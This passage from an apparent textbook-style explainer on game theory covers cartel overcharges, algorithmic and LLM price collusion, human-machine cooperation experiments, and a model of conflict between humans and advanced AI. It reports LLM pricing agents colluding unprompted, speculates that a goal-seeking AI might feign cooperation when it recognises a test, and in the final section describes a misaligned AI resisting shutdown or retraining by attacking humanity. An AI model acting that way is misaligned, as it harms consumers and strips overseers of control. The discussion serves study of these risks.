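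To estimate how much a cartel raised prices, economists must estimate what buyers would have paid without it. *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges*, a page by the economics consultancy Compass Lexecon, cites a 2024 survey by John Connor that covers 709 cartels and puts the median increase at 25%. The underlying estimates use very different methods, and correcting for their biases lowers the typical figure to around 16%. Increases vary widely between cartels. English coal owners raised prices by about 6% to 8% between 1770 and 1845, while American prices for graphite electrodes rose by more than half during a cartel in the 1990s, though costs and demand may explain some of that rise.

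Cartel pricing usually reduces total welfare as well as harming buyers. Suppose that a product costs 8 dollars to make and competing firms sell 100 units at that price. A cartel then raises the price by 25% to 10 dollars, and buyers want only 80 units. The firms gain 160 dollars. Buyers pay that 160 dollars extra for the units they still buy, and they also lose about 20 dollars' worth of net benefit from the 20 units they give up. Every member of the cartel gains, but society as a whole is about 20 dollars worse off.

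Defenders of cartels reply that in industries with high fixed costs, fierce competition can discourage investment that would eventually lower prices. Levenstein and Suslow found studies on both sides, so the example does not prove that every cartel does harm.

Most of this evidence comes from cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records. Undetected cartels might have been better organised, or might have had so little effect that nobody complained. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that the recent decline in enforcement could mean that firms are breaking competition law less or that authorities are catching fewer violations.

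### Pricing software

Members of a cartel have to communicate, which leaves evidence for investigators to find. Pricing software might let rivals keep prices high without any agreement, as algorithms have learned to do in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for this effect among German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017.

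Assad and colleagues couldn't observe which stations used the pricing software, so they looked for abrupt shifts in a station's pricing behavior, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of these shifts came around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, so simply comparing their profits could mislead. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at a brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since headquarters is less likely to be reacting to conditions at a particular station.

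Adopting the software raised a station's margins, the difference between its prices and its costs, but only if it had a competitor nearby. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues also reported that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because if it had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors.

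Repeated-game theory offers a plausible mechanism. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rival matches the cut, so it gains almost nothing if software matches it within minutes. Players in the laboratory likewise cooperated more when they could react faster. But the study observed prices, not the programs that set them, so it cannot show whether any program had learned to punish price cuts.

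Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the worry that competitors who buy software from the same company could end up colluding through it. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using confidential data from competing landlords. In November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using rivals' current private data to set rents. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither the settlement nor the law would obviously apply to two petrol stations with separate programs, no shared data and no agreement, even if their customers paid cartel prices.

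## Experiments in which AI systems play one another

The study of German petrol stations had data on prices but not on the programs that set them. In a simulated market, researchers can inspect the programs and interfere with them. They have done this with two different kinds of AI system. A learning algorithm starts with no information about the game and improves by trial and error, often over hundreds of thousands of rounds. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind current chatbots, has already been trained on a vast amount of text, so researchers can describe the game to it in words and ask for a move.

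### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simple and popular method called Q-learning. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, which estimates what that action will earn now and later. An algorithm that remembers one round of the prisoner's dilemma has four situations (the four possible outcomes of the last round) and two actions, so its table has eight numbers. It usually takes the action with the higher number, but sometimes it picks at random to gather information. After each round it updates only the number for the action it has just taken:

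new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest round gets. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9, and Row's algorithm puts the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation at 20, its highest estimate for any action in that situation. If both cooperate again, the estimate rises to 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (3 + 0.9 × 20), or 20.15. If Column defects, and the highest estimate for the situation that follows is 12, the estimate for cooperating falls to 18.62. The formula has no term for agreements or for what the other player wants.

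In the simulated market, two firms sold similar products. Each firm's algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round, so its table had 3,375 numbers. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. They made random moves less often over time, and Calvano and colleagues stopped each run once neither strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With typical settings, a run lasted about 850,000 rounds.

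The competitive benchmark was the equilibrium of the one-shot pricing game, and the monopoly benchmark was the price two firms would charge if they acted as one. Depending on the settings, the algorithms earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought over the competitive benchmark.

To find out why neither algorithm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by 3% to 4% on average. This response resembles the temporary punishments in the folk theorem. The algorithms never learned grim trigger, probably because random moves during training would have kept setting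 off the permanent punishment.

Two further tests support this explanation. When the algorithms had no memory, and so could not punish, they made little extra profit. When δ was only 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16%, and part of that came from the limited choice of prices. In the main experiment, about half of the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium, and in most of the others an algorithm could have gained only a fraction of a percent by switching to its best reply. However, the strategies were rarely subgame perfect.

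More competitors made collusion harder but did not end it. The firms got 85% of the possible extra profit when there were two of them, 64% with three and 56% with four. When one of two firms had lower costs, the other got a disproportionate share of the gains, although nobody had programmed a rule for dividing them.

The main weakness of the result is the time it takes. A firm that changed its price once an hour would need 97 years to play 850,000 rounds. Prices started to rise much earlier, though. A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then face rivals that had learned elsewhere.

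### Algorithms and people in the same game

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared Q-learning algorithms with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Algorithmic Cooperation*. They used the payoffs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments, with R again at 32, 40 or 48, and trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms for each combination of R and δ. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants in Germany. Each cell of the table gives the share of moves that were cooperative, first for algorithms and then for people.

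| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 19% | 0.4%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 0.9 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that Q-learners and people learn to cooperate under similar conditions, though the human experiments covered only a narrow range of payoffs. Both groups generally cooperated more when the reward was higher and the future mattered more.

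People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve combinations. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where cooperation is both stable and risk-dominant. People cooperated in about 60% of their moves there, while the algorithms almost always defected. People can guess a stranger's intentions and have a lifetime of practice at cooperating, whereas an algorithm has to discover cooperation by chance.

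Cooperation varied widely between runs. At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, the algorithms' average of 39% seems to combine many pairs that cooperated nearly all the time with many that hardly ever did. Cooperation also depended on how the algorithms were trained. With far more random moves during training, they cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 when R was 40 or 48, but when R was 32 their rate fell from 38% to about 8%. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the algorithms within groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 when R was 40 or 48.

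The algorithms also cooperated differently from people, who mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Pairs that trained together often learned win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two players who use win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the running example, each would average 2 points a round, which is inefficient. The strategy is also unstable, since a player who always defects against it would alternate between 5 points and 1, an average of 3.

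An algorithm can learn such a poor strategy because it updates only the estimate for the action it takes. While two algorithms keep defecting, their estimates for defection may fall until cooperation looks better. If both switch at about the same time, they get the higher reward, which reinforces the switch.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that even algorithms with no memory can cooperate much of the time in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from mutual cooperation is large enough. Both algorithms drift into defection, their estimates of its payoff fall, and both return to cooperation. They can't be retaliating, because they don't know what happened in the last round. Kasberger and colleagues report that other researchers have found that prices quickly become competitive if the algorithms also update their estimates for the prices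 they did not choose.

High prices are therefore not enough to show that algorithms have learned to punish each other. Customers pay too much whether or not they have, but the difference matters for stability. A firm could profit by switching to an algorithm that undercuts its rival if the rival's algorithm cooperates by accident, but would lose by doing so if the rival's algorithm punishes price cuts.

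### Language models

In a 2023 version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues reported a test in which two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI LLM, played the same repeated game. Anwar and Georgalos report that the copies cooperated at high rates, mostly using tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. But changing δ or R made little difference to how often they cooperated, so the result is poor evidence that cooperation was stable. If a player cooperates regardless of the incentives, the other player's owner can gain by switching to a program that defects.

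In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and several other models play ten-round games against each other and against simple scripted strategies. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but if the other player defected once, it tended to defect for the rest of the game, even when the other player went back to cooperating.

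Never forgiving a defection can lose a player many points. Suppose Column plays tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in the first of ten rounds. If Row keeps cooperating, she gets 0 once and 3 nine times, or 27 points. If she never forgives him, she gets 0, then 5, then 1 in each of the last eight rounds, or 13 points. GPT-4 was more likely to cooperate again when its prompt (the written instructions it receives) included a statement that the other player could make mistakes. Anwar and Georgalos note that GPT-4, like GPT-3.5, did not respond to changes in the chance of another round.

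GPT-4 had more trouble in games where both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. It kept choosing its preferred option, even against a scripted player that alternated between the two. It coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market similar to Calvano and colleagues'. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, without any instruction to collude. This removes the main practical objection to the Q-learning result, since an LLM does not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. The agents' written plans suggested that they avoided price cuts partly to prevent a price war.

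Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed protecting long-run profits than when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units, although they were above the competitive level in both cases. A firm could raise prices by choosing the first wording without mentioning its competitors, and a regulator who read the prompt might find nothing wrong with it.

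Other researchers have compared models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each member of a group of four 100 points to keep or to put into a common pool. They doubled the pool and divided it equally among the four. A contributor gets back only half a point for each point put in, but the other three members gain one and a half points between them. Everyone gets 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does, yet keeping the points is a dominant strategy for a player who cares only about its own total.

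GPT-4o, which answers directly, contributed 96% of the time, compared with 20% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. When the game was repeated, groups with more reasoning models earned less. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found in 2025 that reasoning models contributed less than some ordinary models in a game where members could punish each other.

o1 made the better choice for itself by the standards of the one-shot game. This is worrying only if its user wanted it to consider the group, and the prompt may not make that clear. If GPT-4o simply tends to contribute regardless of the situation, it may also contribute when others will exploit it.

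The companies have since replaced all these models with newer ones, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a more recent model, GPT-5.2, usually cooperated in the first round and then played much like tit-for-tat, but its opponents were people. Two agents that play this way would cooperate with each other as long as neither defected by mistake.

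### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents with good intentions can still reach a bad outcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the two suppliers in the Traveler's Dilemma, whose service is only as good as the lower-quality supplier's part. Suppose each supplier is an AI agent that cares about the quality of the service, plus a bonus of only 0.04 for choosing the lower quality, or 0.02 if both choose the same. Both agents then want almost exactly what the customers want. But if quality can vary in steps of 0.01, each agent gains by going one step below the other, so the only equilibrium is again a quality of zero.

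Agents may also fail to cooperate because their designers disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) using asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players receive a payoff only if they choose the same concert.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
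| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at either concert is stable and Pareto-efficient. Bach gives the larger total (5 instead of 4), while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more (2 instead of 1). If the players choose the concert by a coin toss that both can see, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5. These have the highest product, so the coin toss fits Nash's bargaining solution with a fallback of zero.

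If one designer trains an agent to maximise total welfare and the other trains an agent to help the worst off, the agents choose different concerts and both get nothing. This can happen even when neither agent is selfish. If Row's agent follows the worst-off rule and Column's maximises the total, each chooses the concert that its own side likes less. The prisoner's dilemma with equal fallbacks doesn't have this problem, because every rule for dividing the gains selects 3, 3.

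Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are the repeated concert game and a version of the coin game in which collecting coins together gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A more equal rule sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a coin alone.

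Some agents used a learned form of tit-for-tat, which follows a cooperative plan based on a chosen moral standard and punishes departures from it. Others used LOLA, a method that accounts for how a player's moves will affect what the other player learns. The researchers then paired some agents that had trained together and others that had trained separately.

In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse when they followed the same standard of fairness and much worse when they followed different ones. Tit-for-tat is designed to protect cooperation, but in the unequal coin game it made the disagreement worse, because agents using it sometimes treated a move that followed another standard as a defection and punished it.

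As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. If the other player seems to be following a different standard on the list, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed standards. In the concert game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

This flexibility creates a new game between the designers. Suppose each can build an agent that accepts both standards or one that accepts only the standard that favours its owner. If we ignore the few rounds lost while flexible agents find a match, the average payoffs are these:

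| | Column's agent is flexible | Column's agent is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Row's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row's agent is rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the designers don't randomise, the only two stable outcomes are those in which one agent is rigid and the other gives way. If both agents are flexible, either designer can gain by making theirs rigid, but if both do so, neither gets anything. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robust cooperation and protection from exploitation. Their agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators seldom do.

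### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce the damage when neither side gives way. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that players give their agents so that every player does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. For example, suppose two countries would otherwise fight over territory worth 10 to each. The war would cost each country 2, and the first would win with probability 60%. On average, fighting would give them 4 and 2, while a lottery with the same odds would give them 6 and 4.

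The lottery doesn't require the countries to agree on who deserves the territory, but their shares still depend on who has the stronger threat. Rawls would therefore have the same objection to it as to Braithwaite's division of the evenings between the two musicians.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) applies the idea to programs that can read each other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their owners, who will meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

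| | Column: slot 1 | Column: slot 2 | Column: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each owner expects the other to give way, Row's assistant will insist on slot 1 and Column's on slot 2, and both will get 0. The owners can avoid this by using programs that renegotiate:

1. Each program contains a default, such as "always choose slot 1", and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones, such as "if we clash, choose slot 3".
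2. Each program reads the other's code and works out what the two defaults would do.
3. If both rules give the same replacement for that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Both players now get 1 instead of 0 when their defaults clash, and nothing changes when the defaults agree on slot 1 or 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about what the players expect, each does at least as well with a program that renegotiates. One assumption is that nobody submits a program that punishes willingness to renegotiate.

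They also showed that players can each secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome this way. In the scheduling game this is 1 for each player, since Row gets 1 if they meet in slot 2 and Column gets 1 if they meet in slot 1. Row therefore risks nothing by accepting slot 3 after a clash. If she were willing to accept slot 2 as well, Column would have a reason to hold out for it.

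Slot 3 is still Pareto-inefficient, because slot 1 is better for Row and no worse for Column. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each player 2 on average. But DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that no stronger guarantee is possible in general, because players who are too optimistic about each other may fail to agree on any further improvement.

Renegotiation may also change what players ask for, but the proof holds fixed what each player expects the other to submit. Suppose Row always asks for slot 1. Without renegotiation, Column gets a payoff of 1 by accepting slot 1 and 0 by insisting on slot 2. With renegotiation, he gets 1 either way, so he no longer has a reason to accept slot 1. If he insists on slot 2, they meet in slot 3 and Row gets 1 instead of 3.

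## Experiments in which people play with machines

AI agents that handle complaints or haggle over prices often deal with people. For decades, researchers have studied how people cooperate with machines, and von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, counted more than 160 such studies. Many earlier experiments found that people cooperate less with a machine than with another person. More recently, people who could chat with an AI system cooperated with it at least as much as others did with a human partner.

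### Exploiting a machine

People might defect against a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations using games played once. They told each participant that the other player was either an anonymous person or an AI system that was being developed to reason like people. The AI system's choices imitated people's choices in the same game.

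In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 100, 70, 30 and 0 points, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI. The gap in expectations was smaller and could easily be due to chance, with 59% expecting a person to cooperate and 52% expecting the AI to. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI.

The result was clearer in a game where one player moves first. The first player can end the game with 30 points each, or let the second player choose between 70 each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. Among second players who were given the choice, 75% chose the equal split when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was the AI. Fear of being exploited cannot explain this, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 13-point gap is statistically significant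 only in a one-sided test, which checks only for lower cooperation with the AI.

People exploited the AI when they could profit from it, and a desire to beat the machine does not seem to explain this. In a stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator finishes ahead of the other player but earns less than by cooperating. In that game, 86% of participants cooperated with a person and 80% with the AI, which is not a significant difference.

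Karpus and colleagues also report that people felt guilty about exploiting a person but not about exploiting the AI. Enough guilt turns a prisoner's dilemma played for money into a stag hunt, in which Row does better to cooperate if she trusts Column. Without guilt, defection is dominant again. Two people with the same expectations of Column can therefore behave differently if only one of them thinks Column is a machine.

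A later study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that people in some cultures do not exploit machines this way.

### Telling people that their partner is a machine

In a repeated game, a machine can respond to exploitation. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and gave the rest false information, so that they could separate the effect of playing with a machine from the effect of believing that the partner was a machine.

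Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm and 41% with people. The algorithm kept cooperation roughly constant over the game by rewarding it, forgiving occasional lapses and punishing prolonged defection, whereas cooperation between people declined. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a machine, which cancelled the algorithm's advantage. This gap was not significant in the first round but became significant in the second and third, whether or not the partner had cooperated so far.

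S++ then adapted to the people. It has a target payoff, which starts at the value of mutual cooperation, and it looks for a new strategy when it earns less than the target. The target falls as others defect, and a lower target makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell furthest when participants knew they were playing a machine, so their suspicion helped make the machine less cooperative.

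Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people tend to do better if they treat the machine like a person. These participants cooperated no more than others who knew they were playing a machine. The advice was probably sound, since participants who cooperated more with the algorithm tended to earn more.

Efficiency and honesty conflict here. If the algorithm passes as a person, both sides may earn more, but only because the real person is deceived. Nobody can ask that person for permission each time, because asking would reveal the machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of letting machines hide their nature in some settings, much as orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen. They acknowledge that such a policy is harder to defend than blind auditions, which make hiring fairer as well as more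 efficient. Even if most people accepted the policy, it would still be unclear whether it is acceptable to deceive those who object.

Communication can also raise cooperation. *Cooperating with machines*, a 2018 paper by Jacob Crandall and colleagues, combined a learning algorithm with a way to send signals. The algorithm reached levels of cooperation with people that rivalled those between people. Anwar and Georgalos report that its ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation. According to Karpus and colleagues, however, this kind of success depended on people believing they were playing another person.

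### Chatting with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested what happens when people know that their partner is a machine and can talk to it freely. Their 234 participants, at universities in Lancaster and Birmingham, each played seven open-ended games with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. Three groups played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and were told in the instructions that their partner was an AI chatbot. One of these groups could not chat, one chatted only before the first round of each game, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played with other people and chatted before every round.

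GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of earlier ones, so participants in effect met a new partner each time. Each point was worth 8 pence, and participants received their earnings from one randomly chosen game.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
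| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| A person | Before every round | 76% | 69% |

A single chat before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. The increase came from the people, since GPT-5.2 cooperated in nearly every first round with or without chat. The share of people who cooperated in the first round rose from 50–65% without chat to 85–93% with chat before every round.

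GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, so defecting against it was usually a poor choice even for people who cared only about money. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns an average of 150 points per game, while constant defection earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an average of 105. Yet an estimated 40% of the people who could not chat defected constantly. Some seem to have learned from experience, because mutual cooperation in this group rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. In the groups that chatted, constant defection almost disappeared.

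The chat probably worked because GPT-5.2 told people what it was going to do anyway. Before a game, 98% of its messages stated a rule for how it would play, most often tit-for-tat, compared with 21% of people's messages. People also discussed payoffs more often with the AI than with each other, perhaps because its long messages about strategy prompted similar replies.

When people chatted with their partner before every round, they cooperated 8 percentage points more often with GPT-5.2 than with a person. The difference fell just short of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Pairs with an AI reached mutual cooperation more often overall, partly because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. Anwar and Georgalos conclude only that they cannot rule out that people cooperate equally with both kinds of partner.

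The strategies seem to differ more. Among people who chatted before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, but hardly anybody seemed to use it against the AI. The most common strategy against the AI was unconditional cooperation, at about 40%, compared with 15% against a person. When people chatted with the AI only once, grim trigger was the most common, at 56%.

Anwar and Georgalos warn that these strategies are hard to tell apart when players defect this rarely, so the estimates depend on the few games in which someone defected. The two groups that chatted with the AI cooperated almost equally often, although their estimated strategies differ greatly.

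Players who said they would cooperate if the other player did so nearly always kept their word. Players who threatened to punish defection carried out the threat only half the time when the other player had just defected. GPT-5.2 made nearly all of these promises and threats, so both findings mostly describe its behaviour. Its leniency fits the theory of renegotiation, but few people took advantage of it by defecting and then apologising.

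### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than they seem to. In the games that Karpus and colleagues used, a participant who exploited the AI earned more and would never play with it again. In the repeated game, somebody who exploits a tit-for-tat player soon loses more than they gained. Karpus and colleagues therefore measured how much money people would give up to benefit a machine, while people in the repeated game could cooperate with GPT-5.2 for purely selfish reasons.

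Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also used a repeated game and found lower cooperation with machines. Their participants could not talk to their partners and had to work out the strategy of an algorithm that was itself still learning. GPT-5.2, by contrast, announced a simple rule and mostly kept to it. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, which reports experiments with a robot that used a related algorithm, cautions that people would probably respond differently to machines with other strategies.

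Talking may also help for reasons unrelated to future rounds. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication increased cooperation with LLMs even in games played once, where people had no selfish reason to cooperate. But they also cite two other 2025 experiments, by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues and by Engel, Großmann and Ockenfels, in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. So familiarity with chatbots has not eliminated people's reluctance. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 participants each played three 50-round games against LLM agents that the researchers introduced under different identities. Anwar and Georgalos describe the behaviour as broadly cooperative, but a sample this small can detect only large differences.

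It is unclear whether people cooperate less with GPT-5.2 than with a person when they cannot chat, because no group in the experiment played a person without chat. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, people who played each other without chat cooperated only 26% of the time, compared with 49% against GPT-5.2, but false signals made cooperation riskier in their game. Dal Bó and Fréchette ran a game without chat or false signals in which cooperation required 27% confidence in the other player, about the same as in the GPT-5.2 experiment. In their game, 61% of people's opening moves were cooperative, close to the 58% against GPT-5.2. This suggests little reluctance to cooperate with the AI, though Dal Bó and Fréchette's participants had far more practice.

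The choice of human comparison group can reverse the conclusion. In a March 2026 draft, Anwar and Georgalos had only the two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2, and compared them with Dvorak and Fehrler's data. The cooperation rate was 85% with GPT-5.2 and 90% among Dvorak and Fehrler's participants who chatted with each other before every round, so the draft concluded that people do not trust an AI as they trust one another. In the human comparison group that Anwar and Georgalos added later, people cooperated with each other only 76% of the time, and the apparent lack of trust disappeared.

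Their own comparison has weaknesses too. The group that played people was in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while the groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster and had two minutes or more. The group without chat was also in Birmingham, so the measured effect of chatting may include differences between the two sets of students. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect the location to matter, because both laboratories recruit similar undergraduates. A modest difference between the students probably would not explain the 35-point effect of chatting, but it might explain the 8-point difference between partners.

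### A partner with nothing at stake

An LLM cannot spend its winnings, so its points may not matter to anybody. Suppose Column in the running example is a machine whose points benefit nobody. Then only Row's payoffs count. Mutual cooperation is no longer Pareto-efficient, because Row could have 5 instead of 3 at nobody's expense. Total welfare is also highest when she exploits the machine. Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational, and on these assumptions it is hard to see why it would be wrong.

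The verdict changes if a person receives the machine's payoff. Karpus and colleagues describe a driver who decides whether to let a self-driving car join a line of traffic. A driver who takes advantage of the car's caution makes any passenger in it wait. An AI agent that negotiates for a small business can likewise lose the owner money.

In an experiment with 1,198 participants, von Schenk and colleagues varied what happened to the machine's earnings. People cared much more about the machine's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive the money than when they knew that nobody would. Their concern was weak when they were told nothing about who would receive it. Earlier experiments differed widely in how they handled the machine's earnings and what they told participants, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

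Stability is also harder to assess when the machine has no stake in the game, because testing for a Nash equilibrium requires payoffs for both players. When a person cooperates with a tit-for-tat program that has no payoffs, we can check only whether the person would gain by changing strategy. For the program's side, we have to ask whether its owner would gain by replacing it.

Whether an owner who wants points would gain by switching to a program that always defects depends on how people play against the AI. If they use tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the owner would lose, because they would soon retaliate. But against somebody who cooperates unconditionally, the new program would earn 37 points a round instead of 30, and the person would get nothing. If 40% of people cooperate unconditionally with an AI, as the estimates suggest, a less scrupulous owner could exploit them. They might retaliate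 once the program began to defect, but GPT-5.2 defected too seldom for the experiment to show whether they would.

### Agreeable chatbots and systems with goals of their own

Companies train chatbots to be helpful and pleasant to users, which probably also makes the chatbots more cooperative in games. This would help explain why many models respond so little to incentives. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares play with a fixed partner to play with changing partners. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing ones, as expected, since a new partner cannot reward or punish what a player did to somebody else. Among the language models, Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

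A player that cooperates regardless of the situation gives us little information about one that cooperates because it wants something. An advanced system with its own goals might cooperate only while cooperation served them. In the game with a continuation probability of 0.8, such a system could look just like GPT-5.2, because cooperating with people who retaliate is also a selfish player's best choice. Some of GPT-5.2's cooperation may even come from calculation, since it works through a problem before answering. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

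The difference would appear when defection brought a higher score, for example in a known last round or against a player too weak to retaliate. Experimenters could vary these conditions with current models. OpenAI's o1 mostly kept its points when contributing to the group did not benefit it, which suggests that agreeable behaviour can disappear when a model reasons about its own score. Even then, the score would be a number in a prompt, and experimenters would not know whether the model wanted it outside the game. A system with lasting goals might also recognise a test and cooperate so that it would be trusted with more later.

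The evidence about people is similarly limited. They cooperated for stakes of a few pounds with a machine that told them its strategy and usually followed it. People might learn from such chatbots that an AI keeps its promises, but they couldn't know from that experience alone whether a more capable system would keep a promise when doing so required a large sacrifice.

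## Game models of conflict and trade between humans and advanced AI

What we know about games between humans and an AI system that could permanently defeat them comes from models, because nobody can run such an experiment. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer what they believe is the first formal model of this conflict. They argue that AI systems should have some of the legal rights that companies have, because this would make people safer.

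Salib and Goldstein are concerned with misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that pursue goals people don't want, that can also do most kinds of human work and carry out long-term plans. These systems would have a real chance of winning a fight with humanity but could not count on winning without heavy losses. They call this moderate power.

### The running example multiplied by a thousand

Their first table describes what happens if the law stays as it is. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

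| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone.

Salib and Goldstein explain why humans and advanced AI would each want to attack the other. A company owns its AI and may delete it at will. If the AI shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the army would then take the company's side. Neither side would stop at a limited attack, because the other could survive and strike back.

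These are the running example's payoffs in thousands, so attacking is dominant and mutual attack is the only stable outcome. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects the worst people can do to it.

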